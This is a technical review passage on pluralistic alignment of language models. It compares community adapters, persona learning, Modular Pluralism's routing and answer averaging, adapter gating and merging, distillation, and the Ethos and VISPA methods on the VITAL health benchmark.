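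Experiments have found benefits both in sharing one adapter between communities and in training separate ones. In *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (2026), one adapter trained on Chinese, Indonesian and Sinhala data together had an average accuracy of 79.6 per cent, compared with 77.0 per cent for three separate adapters. The whole gain came from Indonesian and Sinhala, while Chinese was about the same. In *CoCoA*, one adapter for all ten language settings reduced cultural bias about 91 per cent as much as separate adapters did. On a second measure, where the ideal score is 50, the shared adapter scored 56.2 and the separate ones averaged 50.3. Some of the shared adapter's overshoot may come from interference between settings. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) cites such interference as a reason to train one adapter per culture, and refers to earlier work in which training on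 many cultures together gave worse results than training on one.

### Learning a persona from feedback

PLURAL trains its adapters on finished pairs of answers. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, instead correct each adapter's own answers. Their personas are ways of responding, not moral positions. Two concern tone (warm or impersonal) and two concern detail (concise or thorough). They come from preferences that recur among PRISM's participants. The researchers freeze a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, give each persona an adapter and repeat four steps:

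1. The adapter answers a request without seeing a description of its persona.
2. A critic model compares the answer with the description and writes down what to change and what to keep. If it wants no changes, training skips the answer.
3. The frozen base model acts as a teacher. With the description and the criticism in its input, it calculates how probable each possible next word is at every point in the adapter's answer.
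4. Training moves the adapter's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The loss averages g × KL(teacher ‖ adapter) over all words, where g is 0 for answers that need no changes and 1 for the rest. The criticism matters because answers can fail to fit the same persona in opposite ways. One attempt at a concise reply may include so much background that the solution is hard to find, while another may leave out an essential step.

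After training, a router selects one adapter or a combination for each request. A judge model compared the adapters' answers with those of the base model, which was prompted with persona descriptions selected by the same router. It preferred the adapters' answers 61.7 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. The method also won 59.6 per cent of the time against adapters trained without the criticism, and 54.4 per cent against adapters that imitated the teacher's complete answers. Both sets of adapters also had one adapter per persona, so the experiment doesn't show whether a single adapter trained on all four personas would do as well.

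Three human raters favoured the method less strongly than the judge did. Their majority votes gave it a win rate of 56.3 per cent against prompting on 96 requests, and 56.0 per cent on 100 tutoring conversations. Neither lead is large enough to rule out chance.

For tutoring, Shen and colleagues trained two adapters on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one that explains the material and one that asks questions. Another model simulated the students, each with a hidden preference for one style. The student's next reply took the place of the critic's comments. The researchers tested each adapter on both kinds of student, and the table gives the percentage of student replies without an objection.

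| Tutor | Students who want explanations | Students who want questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.8 | 73.5 |
| Explaining adapter | 81.9 | 68.3 |
| Questioning adapter | 62.3 | 84.1 |
| Prompted base model with router | 77.1 | 82.5 |
| Both adapters with router | 80.6 | 83.5 |

Each adapter did better than the base model with its own students and worse with the other adapter's students, so the two learned different behaviour. Their task was easier than that of PLURAL's adapters, because explaining and questioning are opposite styles, whereas two countries may agree on most questions. Simulated students told to object to the wrong style also give more consistent feedback than real people would.

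Separate adapters can also be combined. For an answer that is both warm and concise, the researchers add 0.75 times the weights of the warm and concise adapters to the base model and subtract 0.25 times the weights of their opposites, the impersonal and thorough adapters. On correctly routed requests, this mixture beat the warm adapter 89 per cent of the time and the concise adapter 72 per cent of the time. Mixing the impersonal and concise adapters gave no clear advantage over using either alone.

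The router chose the right adapter or pair for 426 of 499 test requests. It was less accurate when a student's preference changed during a lesson. It switched to the new adapter at the first opportunity in about 40 per cent of these lessons, and in about a third it had not switched by the end.

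## Routing between community models and combining their answers

Community models are useful only if the system consults the right ones and uses their replies sensibly. The best-known system of this kind, *Modular Pluralism*, was built to help groups that commercial models represent badly. Outsiders can't retrain those models, so *Modular Pluralism* leaves the main model's weights unchanged and adds text to its input.

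### Six community models and three modes

The researchers started from a Mistral chat model with 7 billion parameters and trained six LoRA adapters on it. Three learned from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and three from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning social media posts. The training was ordinary next-word prediction, with one pass through the text and no preference pairs. When a question arrives, the community models write comments on it, and the main model uses these in one of three ways:

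- In **Overton mode**, the main model receives the question with all six comments and writes one answer that summarises them.
- In **steerable mode**, the main model reads the comments, picks the one that best reflects the requested value or group, and answers with that comment in its input.
- In **distributional mode**, the main model answers a multiple-choice question six times, each time with a different comment in its input. The system then takes a weighted average of the six sets of probabilities.

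The first two modes need only text from the main model, so they work with any chatbot. The third needs the probabilities of the answers, which some commercial services don't supply.

Comments can add arguments that the main model might not have produced. When the researchers asked about taking down the forum 4chan, one community model produced the argument that closing it would push its users to more hidden places. But the comments can also be very similar. When the question was about killing an injured animal to end its suffering, four of the six comments gave compassion as a reason and none opposed the killing outright. The main model itself added the view that every creature has a right to live.

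The six models may be similar partly because light training kept them close to the original Mistral. The researchers used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, while LoRA training commonly uses about 10⁻⁴. PLURAL's country adapters were also much more alike than the countries they represent, even though their training was quite different.

### Averaging the communities' answers

If m_i is the comment from community i and w_i is that community's share of the population, distributional mode calculates

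P(y | x) = Σ_i w_i M(y | x, m_i),

where M is the main model, x the question and y an answer. In the 60/40 example, suppose the main model answers A 90 per cent of the time after reading community 1's comment and 20 per cent of the time after reading community 2's. The weighted average is then 62 per cent, which is exactly right for the population.

The table shows what happens when something goes wrong. In the last two rows, the main model would answer A 95 per cent of the time if it had no comments to read. The distances use base 2, as before.

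| Case | A after comment 1 | A after comment 2 | Weights | Combined answer A | Distance from population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 90% | 20% | 60/40 | 62% | 0 |
| Equal weights | 90% | 20% | 50/50 | 55% | 0.06 |
| Weights reversed | 90% | 20% | 40/60 | 48% | 0.12 |
| Main model moves only halfway towards each comment | 92.5% | 57.5% | 60/40 | 78.5% | 0.15 |
| Main model ignores comment 2 | 90% | 95% | 60/40 | 92% | 0.31 |

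With two communities, wrong weights change the combined answer by the error in community 1's weight times the difference between the communities' answers. Here, a weight that is 10 percentage points too high moves the result by 7 points. On a question where the communities agree, wrong weights don't change the result.

It is worse when the main model ignores a comment, and better weights can't fix that. Any weighted average of 90 and 95 per cent lies between them, so no choice of weights can produce 62 per cent. Developers should therefore check the main model's answer after each comment separately before adjusting the weights.

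Minority views within a community can also be lost, because a comment usually argues for one side and a main model that follows it closely will choose that side almost every time. If community 1's comment favours A and community 2's favours B, the system answers A about 60 per cent of the time. That is very close to the true 62 per cent, but it leaves out the minority within each community, which is the caricature from the earlier table. Drawing many comments from each community model and averaging over them would restore the minority views, provided that the community model produces them at realistic rates.

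We can learn little about population weights from the original tests, because the researchers gave all the community models equal weight by default. It is also hard to say what the right weights would have been, since there is no obvious way to decide, for example, what share of Japan's population a model of right-leaning American news should represent.

### What the original tests found

The researchers tested models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma and GPT-3.5 generations, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. They compared the modular system with three alternatives. The first was the main model alone, and the second was the main model with an instruction to reflect diverse values. In the third, the main model used descriptions of the community models to select one, then answered with that model's comment in its input. The researchers call this third method a mixture of experts,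 but it amounts to simple routing.

The table gives results for the chat version of ChatGPT. The value coverage row uses the second of the two automated judges discussed earlier.

| Test | Plain model | Prompted | Routed to one community model | Modular system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value coverage (higher is better) | 24.7% | 16.7% | 27.3% | 54.9% |
| Steering to a value, accuracy | 60.0% | 65.9% | 45.5% | 73.0% |
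| Steering to a US group on OpinionQA, accuracy | 53.1% | 48.9% | 46.0% | 56.4% |
| Distance from national surveys on GlobalOpinionQA (lower is better) | 0.435 | 0.390 | 0.418 | 0.316 |

The modular system came first on all four tests. It led the plain model by only 3.3 percentage points on OpinionQA, but its other leads were larger. Shetty and colleagues later found that prompting did better than the modular system on coverage of health questions.

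The prompted model was a weaker baseline than it could have been. Its prompt included an instruction to reflect diverse values, even in the steering tests, where it also had to answer as a member of one group. These instructions conflict, which may be why prompting did worse than the plain model on OpinionQA. None of the alternatives was a single model trained on the same news and social media posts.

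On GlobalOpinionQA, a base model achieved much of the same improvement without any community models. The researchers ran the same tests on davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model that they assumed to be roughly what ChatGPT was before post-training. With only a prompt, its distance was 0.335. This was 0.100 lower than the plain chat model's distance, a reduction about 84 per cent as large as the modular system's. Adding the community models to the base model lowered the distance further, to 0.274, the best result.

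ChatGPT's distance from US opinion fell from 0.389 with prompting to 0.288 with the modular system, while its distance from Nigerian opinion fell only from 0.365 to 0.321. This smaller gain for Nigeria makes sense given that the community models had learned mostly from American text.

Summarising six comments also takes a capable main model. Adding the community models lowered value coverage from 17 to 15 per cent with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, but raised it from 19 to 36 per cent with the 70-billion-parameter version.

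Averaging slightly worsens performance on questions with a clear answer. For the chat version of Llama 3 8B, the modular system reduced the distance on ambiguous moral dilemmas from 0.393 to 0.329, but increased it on clear ones from 0.012 to 0.024. A developer could limit this increase by averaging only on contested questions, if the system could reliably recognise them.

### Why routing can do worse than no routing

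Consulting a community model lowered ChatGPT's accuracy on OpinionQA from 53.1 to 46.0 per cent. ChatGPT had to choose one of six community models for every question, even when none was suitable. All six represented political leanings, but OpinionQA also asks for the views of people defined by religion, income, education and other traits.

The results for each trait support this explanation. For political parties, where the community models matched the groups, accuracy was 45.7 per cent with or without routing. For religious groups, accuracy fell from 54.6 to 45.0 per cent, and for income groups from 53.5 to 45.0 per cent. A comment from a left-leaning news model is little help in predicting how people on low incomes answer a survey, but the main model still had it in its input.

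Routing improves accuracy only if the router finds a suitable comment often enough. Suppose the main model is right 53 per cent of the time alone, 60 per cent with a suitable comment from a community model and 40 per cent with an unsuitable one. If the router finds a suitable comment with probability r, accuracy is 60r + 40(1 − r), which exceeds 53 only if r is above 0.65. For a group with no suitable community model, r is zero and routing lowers accuracy from 53 to 40 per cent.

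Routing can also make a strong main model less accurate. On OpinionQA, it raised the accuracy of the base versions of ChatGPT and Llama 2 13B by 1.0 and 1.9 percentage points, but lowered that of the chat versions by 7.1 and 4.5. The chat versions were considerably more accurate to begin with, and a small model's comment may have replaced a better answer.

Part of the loss may come from how routing was tested. *Modular Pluralism* describes adding a line such as "In terms of <category>, you are <attribute>" for the prompted and modular systems, but doesn't mention it for routing. If the router didn't receive that line, it had no information about whom to represent.

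Steerable mode also ends up using a single comment, yet it beat the plain model. It chooses after reading all the comments, so it can reject an irrelevant one from a community model that seemed suitable. Every community model has to write a comment first, which adds to the compute needed to run the system.

### Lost comments and missing communities

The system also depends on the main model using the comments it receives. In Overton mode, an entailment model checked whether at least one sentence of the final answer followed from each comment. On average, the final answers reflected 51.2 per cent of the comments. They reflected 57.7 per cent of comments from the social media models and 44.7 per cent of those from the news models, with no significant bias against the left, centre or right.

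This test is lenient because a comment can count as reflected even if the answer keeps only one bland sentence from it, such as a remark that the decision is difficult, and leaves out its distinctive argument. In the final answers, 33.8 per cent of sentences followed from none of the comments, so the main model had added them itself. These additions may fill real gaps, as in the example of the injured animal, but they bring in the main model's own views, which the communities do not control.

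The researchers also tested how much adding a missing group helps. They used CultureBank, a collection of texts about cultural norms, to train one new community model for each continent. Adding the Asian model to the original six reduced the distance from survey answers in Japan and India by an average of 5.2 per cent, and adding the African model reduced it for Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7 per cent. Results for other countries stayed about the same.

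These are percentages of the distance, so a distance of 0.300 would fall only to about 0.284 or 0.280. The effect may be small partly because the models are weighted equally, so a seventh model gets only one seventh of the weight even on questions about its own region. A developer could give the Asian model more weight on questions about Japan, but would then need evidence about how much.

Other results suggest that adding models helps even when they are a poor match. With ChatGPT as the main model, the continental models alone were slightly further from the national surveys than the American political models were (0.322 against 0.316), even though the surveys covered many countries. Combining both sets reduced the distance to 0.300 and raised value coverage from 29 to 38 per cent. Researchers could test how much the match matters by adding the African model and measuring the change for Japan,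 or by adding a second copy of an existing model and measuring the change for everyone.

### Choosing an adapter from its description

Later researchers have developed other ways to choose between adapters or combine them. Most tested their methods on skills such as mathematics and programming, and a few on preferences about style. None of the methods below has been shown to reproduce a community's moral or political opinions, so they are still ideas to try for pluralism.

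*Adaptive Minds* (Shekar and Krishnan, 2026) has the base model pass the whole request to an adapter, whereas the main model in *Modular Pluralism* reads a comment. The base model picks the adapter by reading the request along with each adapter's name and a short description of its specialty. A developer can therefore add an adapter by writing a description, without training a router.

With 30 adapters to choose from, the base model picked an acceptable one for 59 of 60 requests (98.3 per cent), while keyword matching did so for 31.7 per cent. Several adapters had overlapping specialisms, such as three kinds of mathematics, and Shekar and Krishnan counted any suitable one as correct.

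Questions are easier to route by topic than by values, since a question about car-free streets gives few clues about who is asking. Shekar and Krishnan found that when the wording contained no sign of a specialism, the base model usually answered by itself. That default is sensible for skills, but on questions of values it gives the base model's opinions to people who don't mention who they are. The method might work better when users name the view they want, for example by asking how a shopkeeper would see car-free streets.

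Missing specialists were a problem in this experiment too. Routing reduced one model's accuracy by 20.7 percentage points on a set of graduate-level science questions that had no matching adapter. Shekar and Krishnan attribute this drop to adapters that answered in the wrong format, and recommend bypassing the router when no adapter fits.

### Changing adapters within an answer

A request can also need more than one adapter, such as one for mathematics and one for programming. Shah and Wagle (2026), in *MoLora*, choose adapters separately for each token, which is a word or part of a word. If x is the vector of numbers that represents a token inside the model, and A_j and B_j are the two thin matrices of adapter j, the system adds

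Σ_j w_j x A_j B_j

to the layer's normal output. A small neural network, the router, scores every adapter for that token. The system keeps the few with the highest scores and turns those scores into weights w_j that add up to 1.

Shah and Wagle trained four reasoning adapters for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and used a router that can switch between them at each token. With the router, the model beat an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model by between 2.1 and 14 per cent on four tests of mathematics, logic and science. The router did as well as assigning the best adapter to each domain by hand. It had therefore learned to choose well, but switching adapters from token to token had no clear advantage on these tests over using one adapter throughout.

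The method may suit skills better than values. An answer can move from an equation to code, but its moral position has to stay consistent throughout. A reply that changed adapters partway through might give a cyclist's reasons and then a shopkeeper's recommendation. The router's training also penalizes using some adapters much more than others. When communities differ in size, this would push the system towards using each adapter equally, regardless of each community's share of the population.

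Routing can also happen inside a single model. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization*, Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) trained three such models on requests that came with a stated preference, such as how much the reader already knows. They first trained only the routers, then only the experts that the routers selected most often.

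Afterwards, particular preferences tended to depend on small and stable sets of experts. A single model can apparently develop parts that work a little like community models, without a developer assigning a part to each group. Islam and colleagues measured how much the answers overlapped with reference answers, mostly for preferences about style, background knowledge, detail and harmlessness. Their method has not been compared with surveys of what groups believe.

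### Switching an adapter off

An adapter that improves some answers may spoil others, so a system also needs to know when to leave it out. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested this with 12 personas, such as a mathematics expert and a safety monitor. They trained one adapter and a gate that turns it on or off, in five steps:

1. The base model writes requests that suit each persona.
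2. It answers each request twice, with and without a description of the persona.
3. It judges which answer is better, then judges again with the order reversed. The persona wins only if its answer is preferred both times.
4. The adapter learns to give the winning persona answers without needing the description.
5. The gate learns to predict from the request alone whether the persona would win. If the predicted probability is below 0.5, the adapter stays off.

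The table gives the results for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. MMLU is the test of general knowledge mentioned earlier. In MT-Bench, another model rates answers to writing, reasoning and coding tasks on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Method | MMLU accuracy | MT-Bench rating | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 71.7% | 7.56 | 60.3% |
| Expert persona in the prompt | 69.0% | 7.53 | 67.3% |
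| Adapter always on | 67.4% | 7.53 | 59.6% |
| Adapter with gate | 71.7% | 7.76 | 63.7% |

The gate prevented the loss of knowledge and kept about half of the improvement in refusals that came from prompting. It turned on the adapter for about 6 per cent of MMLU questions and 73 to 78 per cent of the harmful requests. But an adapter that is always on doesn't necessarily cause a loss of knowledge. In the same experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU accuracy stayed at 68.4 per cent with or without a gate.

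A community adapter could use a gate in the same way. It might stay off when a resident asks what time deliveries are allowed and come on when she asks whether the street should close. But Hu and colleagues used the base model to judge which answers were better. Members of the community would be better judges, because on a contested question the base model might favor the answer closest to its own views, and the gate would then learn to turn the community adapter off where it is most needed.

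### Merging the weights

The methods so far keep the adapters separate. Merging instead adds several together to make one model before it answers. With a frozen base model W, the merged weights are

W + Σ_i w_i A_i B_i, where the w_i add up to 1.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, tested merging models on three pairs of opposite preferences: simple or expert, concise or detailed, and friendly or unfriendly. They trained six versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, one for each preference, and used GPT-4 to simulate the people giving feedback. For a user who wanted simple, detailed and friendly answers, they merged the three matching versions.

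They also trained a single model on all eight possible combinations of preferences, with the user's preferences written in its input. The experiment therefore compares trained modules with a trained single model, which *Modular Pluralism* did not do. The test had 50 requests, each with eight combinations of preferences. GPT-4 preferred the merged model to the single model in 53.0 per cent of the comparisons that weren't ties, but people preferred it in only 43.8 per cent.

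Merging has a clear advantage as the number of preferences grows. Ten pairs of opposites make 1,024 combinations, but merging needs only 20 separately trained versions. When Jang and colleagues added two new styles, they trained two new versions for merging but had to retrain the single model on 16 combinations. GPT-4 then preferred the merged model 59.1 per cent of the time, though people might have disagreed, as they had in the first comparison. A single model might also manage without seeing every combination if it learned the meaning of each instruction separately.

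These preferences combine easily because an answer can be both simple and friendly. Jang and colleagues never merged opposite preferences. Merging the two communities in the 60/40 example would produce a model with one set of probabilities for everyone, as unlabelled training does.

The merged model might not even match the population average, because averaging the models' weights is different from averaging their answers. Suppose, for simplicity, that merging averages the log-odds of answering A, which are ln 9 ≈ 2.20 for community 1 and ln 0.25 ≈ −1.39 for community 2. The weighted average is 0.6 × 2.20 − 0.4 × 1.39 ≈ 0.76, which corresponds to answering A 68 per cent of the time instead of the population's 62. A real network is more complicated, so the developer would have to measure the result. Keeping the models separate and averaging their answers is a simpler way to match a population.

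### Training one model to imitate a group

Developers can also use a group of models to produce training data for one, a process called distillation. Feng, Panaganti and colleagues (2026), in *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems*, repeat two steps:

1. Several models work together to answer a set of requests. For example, a router may pick the best model for each request, or the models may read one another's answers and revise their own.
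2. Each model trains on the answers that the group produced.

The improved models then form a new group, and the cycle repeats. After up to three rounds, any one of the models can answer alone, so the user no longer has to wait for several.

Across 15 tests of reasoning, knowledge, science, safety and following instructions, individual models improved by an average of 8.0 per cent and the groups by 14.9 per cent. One of the tests, BLEnD, covers everyday life in different cultures, and the average score on it rose from 72 to about 79 per cent with routing. But BLEnD measures knowledge of customs, and a model can correctly answer questions about what people in a country usually eat without representing what they believe.

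In the researchers' main test, groups of models that used routing or merged weights did best, and groups that averaged their probabilities for each next word did worst. Averaging at every word can produce text that begins with one model's argument and continues with another's. Distributional mode in *Modular Pluralism* averages only once, over the possible answers to a question.

Distillation also poses a risk to pluralism because, as Feng and colleagues warn, training every model on the same answers may make the models more alike. In one version of the method, they therefore trained each model on equal amounts of the group's answers, the best single model's answers and its own earlier answers. This mix scored 4.67 per cent better on average than the group's answers alone. Community models would need at least as much protection against becoming alike, since their differences are the reason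 for having them.

If a developer distilled a system of community models into one model, its behaviour would depend on what the training data kept. If each answer were labelled with its community, the model could learn to give each community's view on request. Without the labels, it would learn the average, for the reasons given earlier. Training on Overton summaries could teach it to set out several views at once, but the training data would lack any arguments that the main model had left out of those summaries.

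## Comparing the designs on the same tests

*Modular Pluralism* beat a single prompted model on most of its own tests, but much of that lead disappeared when other researchers repeated the comparison on health questions. Two newer methods scored better than the modular system without training any community models. These results don't show which design is better, because none of the studies trained the single model on the communities' data.

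### Health questions

Shetty and colleagues built *VITAL* by running a classifier over existing surveys, polls and moral situations and keeping items on health topics on which people disagree, such as vaccination, abortion and organ donation. The benchmark has 1,649 situations for coverage, 15,340 items for steering and 1,857 for distributions. People checked a tenth of the items and judged about 80 per cent of those to be about health. The researchers then ran the modular system with eight main models, each in a base and a chat version.

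With every chat version, the prompted model covered more values than the modular system. The gap ranged from 2.9 percentage points (Llama 3 8B) to 18.4 (Gemma 7B). With Llama 2 13B, the prompted model covered 33.0 per cent of the values and the modular system 14.8 per cent.

The prompted model beat the modular system in 14 of 16 comparisons and the plain model beat it in 13, although Shetty and colleagues write that both did so in all cases. The modular system beat both alternatives with the base versions of Llama 3 8B and ChatGPT. With the chat version of Llama 3 8B, it beat only the plain model, by 24.5 to 18.9 per cent.

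The modular system also did badly at steering. All eight plain chat models were more accurate than their modular versions on survey questions about a group's opinions, and five of the eight were more accurate on questions about a value. The other three, all Llama 2 models, scored between 20 and 34 per cent on the value questions alone and between 34 and 35 per cent with the community models. Guessing among the three options would give 33 per cent, so the community models only raised these scores to about the level of chance.

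On the distributional tests, by contrast, the modular system was closer to the target than the plain chat model in 15 of 16 comparisons, and closer than the prompted one in 10 of 16. Averaging makes an overconfident chat model less certain, which could account for some of this advantage.

Shetty and colleagues replaced the community models trained on political news and social media, which may be poorly suited to health, with the continental models. Coverage rose, but by less than 3 percentage points for each of the three main models they tried. Using a main model trained on mental health text lowered the modular system's coverage from 15 to 12 per cent.

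### Values missing from the comments

The modular system can miss a value because none of the community models' comments include it or because the main model leaves it out of the summary. Shetty and colleagues measured the first kind of loss by scoring the comments directly. The six comments together covered 47.8 per cent of the values, so more than half were missing before the main model wrote the summary. The final answers from the chat models covered only 15 to 25 per cent.

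In one situation, a person considers donating a kidney when they have only one. The prompted model mentioned religious and cultural beliefs about the body, but the modular answer did not. None of the community models had raised religion or personal autonomy, so even a perfect summary of their output would have left out both.

The loss in summarising is harder to measure because the test is biased towards longer text. Six comments are longer than one answer, so some of the drop from 48 per cent may come from that bias.

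Shetty and colleagues also replaced the community models with roles. GPT-4o chose six roles from a pool of 60, such as a patient or a community health worker, and a Mistral model with no community training wrote a comment in each role. The comments covered 44.2 per cent of the values with six roles and 49.4 per cent with ten. The community models were also built on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, so the test compares training with prompting fairly directly. Training on partisan text had little advantage over a short description of a role on this test, although the roles were about health and the training text was not.

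### Ethos: many roles for one model

Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, turned this idea into a full method called Ethos. It has three steps:

1. DeepSeek-R1 reads the situation and invents six people with contrasting views. Each has a name, a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty to emphasise, an emotion and a role such as patient or policymaker.
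2. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters writes a comment of about 180 words from each person's standpoint.
3. The main model uses the six comments in the same three modes as *Modular Pluralism*.

On *VITAL*, Ethos covered more values than the modular system with all seven main models that Zhong and colleagues tried. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Ethos's coverage was 44.3 per cent, compared with 22.3 per cent for the modular system and 32.4 per cent for the plain model. The comparison left out the prompted model, which had done best in the earlier study. Across the two papers, simple prompting covered more values than Ethos with four of the seven main models.

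The invented people may not be the main reason for the gain. With only one of them, the Qwen model's coverage was already 38.0 per cent, so nearly half of the improvement over the plain model came before a second person was added. The prompt for each comment also calls for two or three moral values and the relevant rights or duties, which are exactly the kinds of item on the reference lists *VITAL* uses to score coverage.

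Some of the reported figures also conflict. Coverage for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model is 42.7 per cent in the main results but 25.5 per cent in a later table that appears to describe the same set-up. The model's confidence interval is 41.2 to 42.7, so the higher figure is probably correct.

### VISPA: steering a model's activations

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which change from layer to layer. Activation steering adds something to these numbers while the model writes. Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, use it to make one model argue from different values. They start from a pool of 31 values, including tradition, fairness, karma and utilitarianism, and prepare each one in advance:

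1. A language model writes pairs of texts about the same scenario, one that expresses the value and one that opposes it.
2. The researchers run both texts through the steering model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and record its activations.
3. At each of the layers from 10 to 25, they train a linear probe, P(h) = σ(w·h + b), to tell the two kinds of text apart. Here h is the activation vector, and w and b are learned.
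4. The direction for the value is v = w/‖w‖, the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1.

When a question arrives, an entailment model picks the six most relevant values. The steering model then writes six comments, each with one value's direction added to its activations:

h′ = h + εv.

The strength ε is the smallest that makes the probe at least P₀ confident that the text expresses the value. If the probe is not yet that confident, solving for ε gives

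ε = [ln(P₀/(1 − P₀)) − (w·h + b)] / ‖w‖.

For example, if P₀ is 0.9, the probe's score w·h + b is −1 and ‖w‖ is 2, then ε = (2.20 + 1)/2 = 1.6. A text that already expresses the value strongly needs no steering. The main model then combines the comments, as in *Modular Pluralism*. Only the steering model needs open weights, so the main model can be commercial.

The directions affect the text. When Zheng and colleagues replaced them with random ones, coverage with Llama 2 13B as the main model fell from 35.3 to 18.6 per cent. But the random directions may have lowered coverage simply by damaging the writing. A more useful control would be to name the same six values in the prompt without changing the activations.

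Choosing relevant values mattered less. Across six main models, coverage averaged 36.7 per cent with the selected values and 34.7 per cent with six chosen at random. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having six differently slanted comments, whatever the values are. High coverage also doesn't guarantee good answers, since a cruder steering method covered even more values but produced gibberish about ten times as often (6.8 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7).

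Some values in the pool are also rarely selected. Harmfulness was among the six chosen values in 66 per cent of the coverage situations, spirituality in 2.5 per cent and ubuntu, an African ethic of shared humanity, in 0.7 per cent. Neither VISPA nor Ethos trains on text written by a particular community. They can produce an argument from tradition, but they provide no new evidence about how many people in a given place accept it.

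### Results side by side

The table gives averages over the seven main models that all three papers used. Every column except the first uses the chat versions. The Ethos figures are the ones Zheng and colleagues list.

| Test on *VITAL* | Base model alone | Chat model alone | Prompted | *Modular Pluralism* | Ethos | VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value coverage | 17.4% | 26.9% | 31.4% | 20.3% | 29.9% | 36.4% |
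| Steering to a value, accuracy | 50.9% | 53.5% | 53.3% | 44.1% | 45.7% | 55.0% |
| Steering to a group, accuracy | 44.9% | 53.8% | 52.6% | 46.1% | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| Distance on moral dilemmas (lower is better) | 0.172 | 0.302 | 0.259 | 0.218 | 0.247 | 0.202 |
| Distance on polls (lower is better) | 0.263 | 0.368 | 0.364 | 0.318 | 0.263 | 0.254 |

VISPA had the highest coverage, beating the prompted model with all seven main models. On the distributional tests, an unaided base model did about as well as the best of the elaborate methods. The plain chat model was the most accurate on average at steering to a group. A developer who needs only one of these kinds of pluralism might not need any of the three systems.

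VISPA's lead over Ethos in steering to a value may come mostly from a change in the prompt. The original prompt made the model choose one of the test's three labels, but Zheng and colleagues asked for an open comment. In their test with a fixed set of ten values, the open prompt raised average accuracy from 45.6 to 52.9 per cent. With the original prompt, VISPA was therefore no better than Ethos, which averaged 45.7 per cent.

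Ethos's steering results are also uncertain. Zhong and colleagues report an accuracy of 58.3 per cent with Llama 2 7B, but Zheng and colleagues list 38.4 per cent for values and 49.2 per cent for groups, and any average of those two figures would be below 58.3. The difference may come from the model that wrote the comments, since Zhong and colleagues also tried a much larger one, DeepSeek-V3.

Two volunteers compared VISPA's answers with those of other methods on 100 situations. The modular system's answers won 34 per cent of their comparisons, while the plain model's won 14 per cent. The volunteers apparently found the modular answers more pluralistic than the plain ones, although the automated test ranked the plain ones higher.

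### The unexplained distance of 0.56

Zheng and colleagues also ran VISPA on a sample of the tasks from *Modular Pluralism*, with Llama 2 13B as the main model. They report a distance of 0.56 for the modular system on this sample, about twice what *Modular Pluralism* reports for the same chat model.

| Llama 2 13B | Original *Modular Pluralism* result | Later result for *Modular Pluralism* | Ethos | VISPA |
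|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value coverage | 29.4% | 22.2% | 30.0% | 30.3% |
| Steering accuracy | 52.2% for values, 50.8% for groups | 34.5% | 37.7% | 37.3% |
| Distance (lower is better) | 0.238 on dilemmas, 0.286 on surveys | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

Another table in the original paper gives distances of 0.219 and 0.299 for Llama 2 13B. That row matches the 7-billion-parameter model's results in all five columns, so it is probably mislabelled.

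The 0.56 figure first appears in the Ethos paper. Zhong and colleagues re-ran the modular system on the first 1,000 cases for steering and for distributions, and on all 3,133 situations for coverage. Zheng and colleagues say they re-ran every baseline, but they probably copied the results for the modular system and Ethos, since all six figures are identical to the earlier ones.

Neither paper explains the discrepancy. Switching from natural logarithms to base 2 can't account for it, since that would raise 0.286 only to 0.344. At one point, Zhong and colleagues call the measure a divergence, but the divergence would be smaller, about 0.08.

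The choice of cases could affect the survey result. The test has about 14 countries for each question, so if the file groups cases by question, the first 1,000 cover only about 70 questions. But this can't explain why coverage also fell, from 29.4 to 22.2 per cent, on essentially the full set of situations.

Another possibility is that someone added the distances from the two tests instead of averaging them. The original pair adds up to 0.52, and the modular system's distances on *VITAL* with the same main model, 0.254 and 0.305, add up to 0.56. But the figures for Ethos do not fit this pattern, because its two distances on *VITAL* add up to 0.54, not 0.38.

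The re-run system may also have differed from the original. *Modular Pluralism* built its community models on version 0.2 of a Mistral model, but the Ethos paper lists version 0.3. An adapter trained on one version could be less effective on another. Neither paper reports whether this happened.

Until someone finds the cause, the 0.56 is weak evidence against community models. VISPA's coverage and distance scores are about the same as the modular system's original ones, and its steering score is worse. That comparison is rough because the test cases differ.

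The same doubt affects the health results. Between the original paper and *VITAL*, coverage for the plain Gemma chat model rose from 26.5 to 38.6 per cent, while coverage for its modular version fell from 37.6 to 22.2 per cent. These changes may come from the new subject or from a difference in how the researchers ran the system. All three later papers share two authors, so they are not independent replications.

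### Why these comparisons don't settle the question

The modular system differs from a prompted single model in at least three ways. Its community models have trained on extra text, it generates six more pieces of writing for every answer, and it keeps the communities in separate weights. Any of these could explain a higher score. A lower score could come from unsuitable training text or a poor summary, even if separate weights are a good idea.

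Ethos and VISPA remove the community training but keep the extra writing. Their results suggest that much of the benefit of the modular approach doesn't depend on community data, at least on tests that count arguments. None of the three papers gives the single model the same news and posts to learn from.

A few of the studies described earlier come closer to such a comparison because they trained both designs. The shared design worked better in *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* and in Zhao and colleagues' experiments with little data per group, while separate adapters worked better in *CoCoA*. Jang and colleagues' human and GPT-4 judges disagreed about which design was better.

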